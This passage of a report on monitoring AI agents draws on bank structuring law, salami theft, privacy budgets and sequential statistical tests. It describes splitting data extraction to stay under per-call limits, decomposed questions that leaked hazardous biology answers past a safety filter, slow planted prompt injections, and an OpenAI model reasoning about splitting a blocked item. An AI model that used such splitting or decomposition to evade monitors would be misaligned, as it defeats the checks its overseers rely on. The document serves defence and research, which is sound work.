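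In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. The Department of Justice announced a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. The IRS also sent about 1,860 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back. In 2019, Congress passed the Taxpayer First Act, which limits the agency's structuring seizures by law.

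The IRS maintained that it had followed the law throughout. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes Richard Weber, the IRS's head of criminal investigation, as saying that the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of structured money. That is still true of the offence, because the limits narrowed what the government may seize but left the ban on splitting deposits in place.

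### Reports filed and reports used

Most currency transaction reports go unread. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal by the end of that period. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. In fiscal year 2023, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports through the portal and those systems combined.

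Many of the reports record the routine takings of food shops, restaurants and petrol stations. If the limit had risen with inflation, businesses would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year. Banks may exempt some regular customers, but large banks told GAO they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

A report that no one has opened may still be useful, because investigators search the whole collection and can't know in advance which names they will need. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important to investigations or prosecutions. However, an estimated 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

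A count of opened reports would miss one effect of the $10,000 limit. Many officials told GAO that criminals who know about the limit change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes them easier to detect in other ways. For example, splitting cash can lead a bank to file a suspicious activity report. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 structuring activities in such reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

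Suspicious activity reports can also be too numerous to be useful. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators told banks that a transaction at or near $10,000 does not by itself require one. The bank must have some further reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade reporting requirements. It also doesn't have to document a decision not to file. FinCEN's announcement (2025) quoted John Hurley, a Treasury official, as saying that the reports should provide useful information and not overwhelm the system "with noise".

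The guidance clarified the existing rules without changing them, and banks may still use automated systems to look for structuring. Under the guidance, five daily deposits of $9,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file a report. But if the customer had first brought in $10,500 and taken back $1,500 after hearing about the form, the bank would have good reason to suspect structuring.

### What carries over to agents

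A company can apply the aggregation rule to an agent by adding up what it does for each principal, the person or organisation it acts for. In the example of the 50,000 customer records, the total should carry over when the user opens a new session, so that the user cannot reset it. Banks also add up cash by the person who handles it, and a company can similarly keep a total for each agent. That total would catch the support agent that gradually saves most of the customer table to a shared folder while serving hundreds of people. These totals fail when one person's steps are spread across organisations that do not share their records, as Ratzlaf showed by going from bank to bank.

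A company's policy could also forbid dividing a job to get around a limit, however small the pieces and however long they take. Based on the law after 1994, a workable standard of proof would be that the user or agent knew about the limit and meant to evade it, whether or not they knew that evasion was against the rules. Purpose may be easier to prove for an agent than for a bank customer, because an agent's aim can appear in its reasoning, as it did when the OpenAI model split up a blocked item.

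Such a policy must allow legitimate jobs that are too big for one call. The company therefore has to say which limits apply to a single call and which apply to the whole job, and give users a way to ask for higher limits.

Steps just under a limit deserve even less weight as evidence for agents than for bank customers. An agent that may read 200 records per call will often request exactly 200, because that finishes a large job in the fewest calls. A run of such requests is a reason to check the rest of the trajectory or ask the user what the job is for. The IRS usually seized the money before asking questions, which harmed owners who had good explanations. A company can't always let the agent keep running until the user answers, because it can't take back records that someone has already copied, but it can pause the agent while it asks.

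## Running totals and budgets

A bank's daily cash total is one of the simplest aggregate checks. The bank adds up one quantity for one person and files a report when the sum passes a limit. A company can do the same with anything an agent spends or gives out, such as money, customer records or emails. It then has to decide whose steps to add together, how long to keep counting and what total to allow.

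### Two salami thefts

Salami theft means stealing amounts too small to notice from many accounts or transactions. Michael Largent, a 22-year-old Californian, did it with the tiny test deposits that online brokers send to confirm a new customer's bank details. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plumas Lake Man Charged with Computer Fraud* (2008), he used false names, including those of cartoon characters, to open or try to open more than 58,000 accounts at E*TRADE, Charles Schwab and other firms between November 2007 and May 2008. He obtained or tried to obtain more than $50,000, an average of less than a dollar per account.

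Largent wrote a script to open the accounts, and each deposit was between one cent and two dollars, according to Softpedia's *Ordered to pay back what he stole times, four* (2009). The firms had set no limit on the number of accounts or test deposits, so the prosecution focused on his false identities. E*TRADE and Schwab each discovered the scheme and reported it to the authorities. Largent pleaded guilty, as American Banker's *Law Enforcement 3, Fraudsters 0* reports, and was sentenced to 15 months in prison and ordered to pay more than $200,000.

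Each account looked like a new customer with one small deposit, but the money moved to bank accounts and prepaid cards that Largent controlled. A broker that totaled test deposits by destination would have had a good chance of spotting him early, unless he used a new destination every time.

A much larger scheme began in about 2006. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, described it in a court filing, *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010). Unidentified people, probably abroad, had charged more than $10 million to over 1.3 million credit and debit cards. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and most cards were charged only once. The charges came from more than 100 fake merchants, which had websites and phone numbers and used the tax numbers of real companies. Sixteen other companies received the money and sent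 it overseas. At least 14 people in the US had formed these companies, apparently after answering spam emails that offered finance jobs.

A running total for each card would have caught nothing, because each card usually had only one charge. A total for each merchant would have done little better, since $10 million over 100 merchants and four years is about $25,000 per merchant per year, which is modest for a small shop. The average receiving company took in more than $600,000, but the FTC's list shows at least 323 bank accounts in the sixteen companies' names, or about $31,000 per account. The people behind the scheme used many accounts, so only a total for those people would have reached $10 million, and no ledger could keep that total because nobody knew who they were.

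The scheme came to light through its victims, more than 1,000 of whom complained to the FTC. The Boston Globe also reported on a mysterious charge of about 25 cents from "Adele Services". According to CRN's *FTC Cracks Down On Micropayment Credit Card Scam*, victims reported or contested only about 10% of the charges. A federal court froze the companies' assets before any trial, and the FTC noted that its complaint was not a finding that they had broken the law.

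### The ledger, step by step

For each principal and each resource, the company stores one number, S, and updates it at every step:

S(t) = d·S(t−1) + x(t)

Here x(t) is the new amount, such as the number of records in the current call, and d is the share of the old total that the ledger keeps. When d = 1 the ledger keeps the whole total, and when d = 0 it keeps none of it and works as a per-step check.

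Before a step takes effect, the check calculates x(t) and the new total. If the total is at most the budget B, the check allows the step and stores the new total. Otherwise, it blocks the step or pauses the agent for review, and it doesn't count records that never left the database toward the principal's total.

In the example of the 50,000 customer records, suppose B is 2,000 and d is 1. The agent requests 200 records per call, so the tenth call brings the total to 2,000, or 4% of the table, and the check stops the eleventh.

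The database should report how many records it returned, because an agent's own account of what it read may be wrong. The ledger has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. If ten calls of 200 records each start together when S is 1,800, and each reads S before any of the others updates it, all ten pass and S rises to 3,800. The check prevents this by reserving each call's amount before letting the call start.

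The budget should be based on the loss the company can tolerate. Suppose it could cope with losing 5,000 records and thinks one person might secretly control two accounts. Each account can then have a budget of 2,500 records, provided the check blocks the agent immediately. If the check only alerts a reviewer, who takes ten minutes to stop an agent that reads 200 records a minute, the company loses another 2,000 records through each account, so the budget has to fall to 500.

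The company also has to compare this figure with what ordinary work requires. If honest agents often need 1,000 records a day, a daily budget of 500 will cause frequent false alarms. Raising the budget until the alarms stop would mean accepting a loss the company had called intolerable. It could instead block automatically, which would bring the budget back up to 2,500, or hide the most sensitive fields so that each lost record does less harm.

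### How long to keep counting

A ledger with d = 1 eventually stops every busy agent, so most limits stop counting old amounts over time. A fixed window resets the total to zero at a set time, such as midnight. A sliding window always covers the last 24 hours. A decaying window removes a share of the total as time passes. The table compares all three for a budget of 2,000 records, where the decaying total loses 10% each midnight.

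| Window | Most records in any 24 hours | Time to copy 50,000 records | What the company stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, reset at midnight | 4,000 | 25 days | One number |
| Sliding, last 24 hours | 2,000 | 25 days | Time and size of each recent call |
| Decaying, 10% a day | 2,200 | 241 days | One number |
| Lifetime, distinct records only | 2,000 | Never | Which records the principal has read |

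A fixed window is weakest around its reset. If a budget of 2,000 records resets at midnight, an agent can read 2,000 records at 11:50 p.m. and another 2,000 at 12:10 a.m., which is twice the budget in 20 minutes. A sliding window prevents this but requires more storage.

The decaying window looks far stricter in the table, partly because it allows less ordinary work. With d = 0.9, once the total has reached 2,000, each midnight frees up only 200 records. Over the long run, an agent can read at most (1−d)·B records per day. To allow a steady 2,000 records a day, the company would need a budget of 20,000. An agent could then read 20,000 records on the first day and finish the whole set in 16 days. A decaying total therefore suits agents that are usually quiet but have occasional busy days.

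The running total should decay with elapsed time, not with the number of steps. If it shrank by 10% at every step, seven calls that returned no records would cut it by more than half, and the agent could then continue.

None of these three windows stops a patient agent from copying the whole table, since a cap of 2,000 records a day still lets it copy all 50,000 in 25 days. Dropping old amounts from the total makes sense when the harm fades, as with the load on a server. It makes much less sense for copied records, because whoever copied them still has them after they drop out of the total.

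The company therefore also needs a lifetime count of distinct records, which is a ledger with d = 1 where x(t) counts only records the principal has never read before. An agent that opens the same 500 customers' records every working day uses 500 of its lifetime budget, however long it runs. For a table of 50,000 records, the company can store one bit per record, or about six kilobytes for each principal.

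A lifetime limit will eventually stop honest agents too. A support agent that serves 40 new customers a day reaches 2,000 distinct records after 50 working days. So the lifetime limit should probably be higher than the daily one, say 10,000, and reaching it should lead to a review rather than a permanent ban. The daily limit gives reviewers time by slowing the copying until the lifetime limit stops it.

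*PlanTwin* (2026) gives some idea of how budgets without a reset affect planning. In this system, an agent gets help with planning from a cloud model, and a gatekeeper limits how much the cloud model may learn about each private object, such as a file. The researchers let these budgets run down over 58 tasks. The average plan-quality score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but this average hid a drop from 0.753 to 0.520 on coding tasks. Those tasks kept returning to the same objects, so the gatekeeper had to start withholding details.

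A long window also doesn't help if the leak happens quickly. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked leaks of protected information from groups of agents over 20 turns. Disclosures rose from 0.02 per trajectory after one turn to 0.32 after twenty, but 60% of them happened between the first turn and the third. In a system like that, the size of the budget matters more than the length of the window.

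### Harmless answers that reveal a secret

The ledger so far counts any 200 records the same. This doesn't work when an agent asks for totals and averages, because someone can work out a private fact from answers that don't contain it.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows this with a made-up college of 12 employees. The college's database answers questions about groups but refuses any that cover fewer than two people or more than ten. A questioner wants to learn the salary of Dodd, the only woman among the computer science professors. The database reveals that the total salary of all five women is $90,000, and that the total for the four who are not computer science professors is $75,000. The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

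The questioner needs some knowledge of the target to use this trick and has to redesign it for each person. Denning and colleagues found a more general method that uses the same group, called a general tracker, for every target. If the database refuses queries about groups smaller than k or larger than n−k, where n is the number of people in it, any group of between 2k and n−2k people can serve as the tracker. In the college, the seven men qualify.

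The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), then asks for the same total for everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). The two answers together count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for the whole college, $194,000, again leaves $15,000.

Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist as long as that minimum is no more than a quarter of the database, and Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have one and that it is usually easy to find. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still leave individual records exposed.

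A ledger that counted answers would record only two in the first example, and a budget small enough to stop that would also block useful work. The amount x(t) therefore has to depend on what an answer reveals when combined with earlier ones. *Secure Databases* (1979) pointed out that the access controls of the time could not account for such combinations. Even the controls that tracked where information came from kept no record of what the database had already given out.

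Another option is to add errors to the answers, but the errors must be large enough. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this for a database that holds one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, for each of n people. A user may ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1. If every answer is off by much less than the square root of n, the user can reconstruct nearly all the bits by asking about random groups, and the number of questions needed is not much larger than n. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of at most 5 in answers in the thousands protect almost nobody.

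This is because each answer rules out many possible versions of the database. Take a version that has the wrong bit for 1,000 of the 10,000 people. A random group includes about half of these errors, and some raise the count while others lower it. They don't cancel exactly, so the count is typically off by about 16. If the database's answers are accurate to within 5, each random question has a roughly even chance of ruling that version out. After enough questions, only nearly correct versions remain.

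*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) applied this kind of reconstruction to published census results. The Census Bureau has since used differential privacy, a method that sets the amount of noise according to how many questions the database will answer.

### A budget for information

Differential privacy limits how much any answer can depend on one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible answer y,

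P[M(D) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) = y]

When ε = 0.1, including any one person's data can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105), so the answer is weak evidence about that person.

For a question that counts people, the database can achieve this by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which barely affects a count of 5,000. But if someone subtracts two such counts to find out about one person, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 20, which hides the change of at most 1 that the person could make.

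Repeated questions weaken the protection, since the noise averages out. In *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), Steinke explains how to keep count. The simple rule is to add up the values of ε, because the likelihood ratios of independent answers multiply and so their exponents add. For 100 questions at ε = 0.1, the total is 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, this guarantee allows the answers to be about 22,000 times as likely with one person's data as without it, which protects very little.

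That total describes the worst possible luck. In Steinke's example, it is reached only if the noise in all the answers falls in the same direction, and for 100 answers the chance of that is one in 2^100. Usually some answers point towards the truth about a person and others away from it, so the evidence partly cancels out. If the designer accepts a small chance δ′ that the guarantee fails, the original advanced composition theorem gives a lower total:

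ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1)

For 100 questions at ε = 0.1 and a δ′ of one in a million, the first part is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05, for a total of 6.3.

| Questions at ε = 0.1 | Simple total | Advanced bound, δ′ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

When there are only a few questions, the simple total is lower, and the designer can use whichever is smaller. The advantage of the advanced bound grows with the number of questions, k, because its first term rises only with the square root of k.

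Even 6.3 overstates the loss. A later version of the theorem in Steinke's chapter replaces the second part with ½·k·ε², which reduces the total to about 5.8. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) reports comparisons in which the advanced bound was 30 to 40% above the best possible value, so the true figure for this example is probably closer to 5. More accurate accounting lets the database answer more questions within the same budget without weakening anyone's protection.

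The designer sets an overall budget and divides it among the questions. A larger share makes the answer to a question more accurate but leaves less for the rest. When the budget runs out, the database has to stop answering new questions. The guarantee also holds if the questioner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as an agent would.

Totals also add up across organisations. If two agencies each keep their total for the same people at 3, the combined total for everything they publish is at most 6, even if the agencies never communicate. The banks that Ratzlaf visited had no such guarantee. But a third agency with the same limit would raise the maximum to 9, and nobody is in charge of limiting the sum. The same arithmetic applies within a company whose users might share their answers, so one budget for the whole database is safer than one for each user.

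According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), large technology companies have deployed differential privacy successfully, but a lack of standards makes it hard for buyers to judge vendors' promises. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how to assess them. A buyer should at least ask for the total ε, since a low ε per question gives little protection if the number of questions is unlimited.

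Differential privacy suits agents that need only statistics, such as counts of late deliveries by region. A support agent that has to post a parcel can't use an address with noise added, so it needs exact records and a ledger that counts them.

### The same idea for language models

A language model can also reveal something forbidden through answers that are harmless separately. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tried to put a budget on this. They consider someone who wants the answer to a forbidden question and asks the model permitted ones. What matters is how much more confident that person becomes in the right answer. If their confidence rises from p to p′, the leakage is

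p′ · ln(p′/p)

The logarithm measures how many times larger the confidence has become, and multiplying by p′ gives more weight to cases where someone ends up nearly sure. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. They kept only questions that a safety filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged as unsafe, and used the same filter to guard a larger model. They then used a small model to try to extract the answers from the larger one, either through related subquestions or with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a forbidden answer directly. With a Mistral model as the attacker, average leakage on biology was 0.95 from subquestions and 0.43 from the jailbreak. With a Llama model, it was 0.59 and 0.28. Subquestions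 also leaked more on chemistry, although with Mistral that difference could be due to chance.

The filter hardly noticed the subquestions. An attack typically took six exchanges, and on average the filter flagged between 0.03 and 0.34 of them.

Glukhov and colleagues then define a limit like the one in differential privacy. If no single answer can leak more than ε in expectation, whatever the attacker asks and already believes, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. This term is needed in general because two answers together can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. It disappears if, for example, the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

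The proposed defence limits leakage by randomly withholding answers. The user receives the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. The value of t is ε, the leakage allowed per answer, divided by the most that any single answer could leak, capped at 1. Suppose the worst answer leaks 1 and the provider wants a total of at most 1 over 100 answers. Each answer may then leak 0.01, so t is 1% and, on average, 99 of the 100 replies are empty.

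An honest user would also get 99 empty replies, so the model becomes only 1% as useful wherever the provider applies the defence. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that any defence that meets the limit also restricts what honest users can learn. The restriction is tightest for users whose questions are close to the forbidden ones, such as chemistry students.

The experiments tested the attack but not the defence. To run the defence, a provider would need to know the worst leakage over every possible question and attacker, which nobody can calculate for a general-purpose model. The paper's main practical contribution is therefore its measure of leakage, which testers can use when they know the right answers.

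### Why meaning is harder to count

Customer records are numbered, so a company can tell whether an agent has read one before and how many are left. It can't track facts in a paragraph this way, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. A fact's value also depends on what the reader already knows. One missing detail may be useless to a beginner but crucial to someone who knows the rest. In the formula of Glukhov and colleagues, the reader's existing knowledge is the p that the attacker starts with, which the company can't observe.

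Text can also give away a secret without stating it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word and told them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared in any story, so a ledger that searched for it would have recorded a total of zero, but a reader could still detect it up to 79% of the time. One model hiding the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. The smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, did not leak the word, but larger ones did.

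Researchers have tried to estimate leakage with a trained model instead. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a monitor that scores how much each of an agent's outputs reveals about a password or other credential. The monitor adds up the scores and warns, edits or blocks as the total nears a budget. It is meant to catch slow leaks that a check on each turn misses. The method behind the scores estimates a lower bound on the information released, so the true amount may be higher. Enforcing a budget requires an upper bound, which the researchers do not claim to have.

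Even with a sound ledger, a budget that leaves room for useful answers may be too large to protect a small secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) keeps private documents on the user's machine and gets help from a cloud model, which can learn about them only through the answer. Its ledger measures leakage in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. The median answer used 10 nats, and a budget of 16 nats per answer kept much of the improvement the system achieved without a budget. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so revealing all of it takes only ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats, which is within that budget.

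Budgets work best where a company has something to count. The guard that stopped every overrun in the calendar test by Pandey and colleagues had a clear list of disclosures to add up. A company can make disclosures easier to count by restricting what an agent may send. If an agent can reply to outsiders only by choosing one of eight fixed messages, each reply carries at most three bits of information, whatever the agent knows and whoever reads it. These bits still add up over several replies. A six-digit code contains just under 20 bits, so seven replies are enough to carry it.

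## Adding up weak evidence over time

Many of an agent's steps have no amount to count against a budget. A detector may still rate them as slightly suspicious, and a company can add up those ratings instead. Statisticians developed methods for this in the 1940s and 1950s, and network defenders have used them against attacks that arrive in small pieces.

### The evidence in one step

Suppose a detector flags 1% of an agent's harmless steps and 5% of its harmful ones. A single flag is almost useless, because harmless steps far outnumber harmful ones and produce most of the flags. But each harmful step is five times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one, so the gap in the number of flags between a harmful trajectory and a harmless one grows as harmful steps accumulate.

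The log-likelihood ratio measures how far one result x, flag or no flag, should shift the balance between the two explanations:

z(x) = ln( P[x | harmful] / P[x | harmless] )

If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the sum over a trajectory contains all the evidence the detector has produced. A flag adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 to the sum, and a step without a flag adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041, so it takes 39 unflagged steps to cancel one flag.

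On average, a harmful step raises the sum by 0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 = 0.041, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.025. The near match between the harmful step's average and the 0.041 subtracted for an unflagged step is a coincidence.

### Wald's two thresholds

Abraham Wald's sequential test keeps adding evidence until the sum crosses one of two thresholds. The designer chooses a recall β and a false-positive rate α, and sets the upper threshold at ln(β/α) and the lower one at ln((1−β)/(1−α)). For a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, these are ln 900 = 6.8 and −2.3. The test raises an alarm if the sum reaches 6.8, clears the agent if it falls to −2.3, and otherwise continues to the next step.

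Any series of results that ends at the upper threshold is at least 900 times as likely in an attack as in harmless work. In an attack, the probabilities of all such series add up to at most 1, so harmless work has at most a 1/900 chance, about 0.11%, of ending at the upper threshold. This limit holds however long the trajectory runs.

At an average gain of 0.041 a step, the sum takes about 165 harmful steps to reach 6.8. By then the detector has flagged about eight steps, compared with one or two in harmless work of the same length. The number of steps needed depends heavily on how well the detector tells harmful steps from harmless ones. In this table, it always flags 1% of harmless steps, and the designer is assumed to know how often it flags harmful ones.

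| Harmful steps flagged | Average gain per harmful step | Steps to reach 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 47 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 165 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 1,740 |
| 1% | 0 | Never |

When the two rates are close, the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, so halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) applies this classical result to safety tests.

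Real attacks also contain harmless steps. If half the steps are harmless, the detector flags 3% of all steps, the average gain falls to 0.008 per step, and the sum takes about 820 steps to reach 6.8. About half of these attacks would reach the lower threshold of −2.3 first, and the test would clear them. If fewer than about 38% of the steps are harmful, the sum falls on average. A designer who expected an even mixture could calculate the evidence for a 3% flag rate instead, which would cut the 820 steps to about 520, but designers rarely know the mixture in advance.

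### Resetting at zero

A plain sum also lets an agent's earlier harmless steps offset later harmful ones. A thousand harmless steps lower the sum by about 25. If a prompt injection then takes over the agent, about 760 harmful steps are needed to raise the sum to 6.8. With a test that clears the agent once the sum falls to a lower threshold, monitoring would have ended long before the takeover.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

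S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t)), starting from S(0) = 0

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Because S never falls below zero, an attack that begins at step 1,001 takes no longer to detect than the same attack beginning at step 1. The reset also helps with mixed attacks, since early unflagged steps no longer offset later flags. In the half-harmless example, it shortens the average wait from about 820 steps to under 500. Reviewers can use the last moment when S was zero as an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to locate the hostile part of a prompt.

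The drawback is that Wald's limit of 1/900 no longer applies. Every return to zero gives harmless work another chance to trigger the alarm, and if the work continues long enough, it eventually will. Designers therefore measure false alarms by the average number of harmless steps between them, which in this example is in the tens of thousands. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate, assuming independent steps and known flag rates. *SafeDream* (2026), which applies CUSUM to conversations with chatbots, notes this result.

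### When harmful and harmless steps look alike

If the detector also flags 1% of harmful steps, every result adds ln 1 = 0 to the sum. Combining the scores another way doesn't help. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for spotting failing agent runs from scores on each step, states that if successful and failed runs produce identically distributed scores, no test on those scores can beat guessing.

The 250 calls to the customer table are an example of this. Scoring each call separately gives a detector no evidence to add up, but counting the records gives it a total that grows with the calls.

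Adding a different kind of evidence can help catch attacks that accumulating more of the same kind would miss. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected two types of record for 4,047 agent sessions. One contained the agent's transcript, prompts and tool descriptions, and the other contained the system calls that its tools made to the operating system. A tampered tool might do what the user asked while secretly copying a password file. The transcript would look normal, but the system calls would show that the tool had opened the file. Detectors that used only one type of record did poorly on some attacks that the other type revealed, and detectors that used both generally performed better.

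### Port scans

In a port scan, an attacker looks for vulnerable servers by trying to connect to many addresses on a network. Connecting to one address is normal. But honest visitors usually know which addresses have a server, and the attacker doesn't, so most of the attacker's attempts fail.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, turned this into a Wald test. They assumed that an honest visitor's attempts succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%, so each failure is four times as likely from a scanner. With a target recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio has to reach 99 to flag a visitor as a scanner. Three failures in a row give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and a fourth raises the ratio to 256, which is above the threshold. Each attempt by such a scanner adds 0.83 on average to the natural log of the ratio,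 about 20 times as much as a harmful step in the agent example, so the test needs very few attempts.

They ran the test on a day of connection logs from each of two research laboratories and compared it with two widely used intrusion detection systems, Bro and Snort. Bro, as the laboratories had configured it, flagged a visitor once it had tried 20 different addresses. Snort flagged a visitor that tried five addresses within 60 seconds. These are the results for the larger laboratory.

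| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Average addresses tried before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The recall figures make the sequential test look better than it is. Of the 813 scanners in this comparison, 692 were visitors that Bro had not identified. Jung and colleagues classed these visitors as scanners because at least 80% of the addresses the visitors tried had failed to respond. The test uses the same feature, and Jung and colleagues admitted that the argument was "nearly circular". The sequential test also caught all of the other 121 scanners, which Bro had already identified, after four addresses on average.

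The test wrongly flagged 30 of 2,811 harmless visitors, or 1.1%, close to the target of 1%. Almost all of the 30 were web crawlers, which do scan the site, or proxies, which pass on traffic from many people.

A slow scan doesn't escape this test, because it counts attempts and has no time window. But an attacker who knows of some working servers can mix in successful connections, which have the same effect as the harmless steps in a mixed attack. Jung and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They also tested each remote address separately, so a scan shared among many machines could stay below the threshold for every address.

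### Password guessing from thousands of machines

*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) is about attacks split across many machines. SSH is a standard way to log in to a computer remotely, and attackers try to break in by guessing passwords. If each of a thousand machines makes a few guesses an hour, each looks like a person who has forgotten a password.

Javed and Paxson therefore kept one sum for the whole site, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They took password logins in batches of 100 and counted the failures in each. An ordinary batch had about 7, and they wanted to detect a rise of 10. They added half that rise to the ordinary level, which gives 12, and applied CUSUM:

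S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + failures − 12)

An ordinary batch lowers the sum by 5, and a batch with 17 failures raises it by 5. With the threshold at 20, the fifth such batch in a row sets off the alarm. They calculated how the choice of threshold affects false alarms and delay:

| Threshold | Batches between false alarms | Batches to detect the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 5 |
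| 30 | 99,548 | 7 |

Each increase of 10 makes false alarms about 26 times rarer and delays detection by only two batches. In theory, a designer who can tolerate a little more delay can remove most false alarms.

In logs from 2005 to 2012, the method found 99 periods of apparently coordinated guessing. Nine were false alarms, and the other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 machines. In one campaign in 2009, 1,734 machines made about six guesses an hour each. Attackers broke into accounts in two campaigns, one of which the laboratory seems never to have noticed.

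Nobody had a complete list of the attacks, so the recall is unknown. A simpler check that counted each machine's failures across the whole site could also have found many of the campaigns. Javed and Paxson highlight three that this check would have missed.

The site-wide sum shows that an attack is under way but not who is taking part. To separate the attackers from honest users, Javed and Paxson looked, partly by hand, at past successful logins and at which machines shared targets. A company could likewise pool the flags from all its agents to detect an attack spread over many accounts, but it would then also have to separate the attackers from honest users.

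### Scores from an agent's steps

Detectors for language models often return a risk score instead of a flag, and a monitor should add up these scores rather than average them. Twenty messages that each score 0.3 average 0.3, the same as one such message, because an average can never exceed the highest score. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves a version of this for weighted averages and proposes a score that combines the highest risk with how often risk recurs and how many types of risk appear. In testing, this score caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. The two groups came from different datasets, so some of this result may reflect differences between the datasets.

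Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested CUSUM on agents that read planted instructions. The detector scored each piece of text from 0 to 1 and raised an alarm at 0.50. Harmless text scored about 0.43, so the sum added only the excess over that. In tasks involving code repositories, Corll planted four instructions per trajectory, each scoring below 0.50. Growth in the sum separated these attacks from harmless insertions with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.42 for growth in the highest single score. These figures come from only four attacks and six harmless cases, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how well it would work in practice.

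In a wider set of tasks, including file downloads and shopping, the AUC fell to 0.17. The detector gave nearly every action, harmful or harmless, a score of about 0.42. The planted instructions added nothing to the sum, as the theory predicts for steps that look alike. Corll tried other baselines, but none fixed the problem.

### Modelling the stages of an attack

A plain sum ignores order. Reading a password file and then contacting an outside server is more worrying than the reverse, but both orders give the same total. A hidden Markov model accounts for order. It represents an attack as a sequence of stages that the monitor can't observe directly, each of which tends to produce certain kinds of tool call. Given the probabilities of moving between stages and of each kind of call within a stage, the monitor can compute the most likely stages behind the calls it has observed.

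*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) describes such a monitor for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its six stages are exploring the available tools, building trust, injecting instructions, gaining access to more sensitive things, spreading to other systems, and sending data out. The monitor uses 20 numbers to represent features of each call, such as whether it reads or writes and how sensitive its inputs are. It then assigns the call to a stage and applies five rules to the last ten calls. Two rules block a call, for example when an agent reads sensitive data and then sends it over the network within five steps. The other three warn a human reviewer.

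In one example, an attacker uses a banking agent to check a balance, list the saved payees, add a new payee and transfer money. ChainWatch would assign these four calls to stages one, two, four and six. It would issue a warning at the third call because of the jump from stage two to stage four, and it would block the fourth call.

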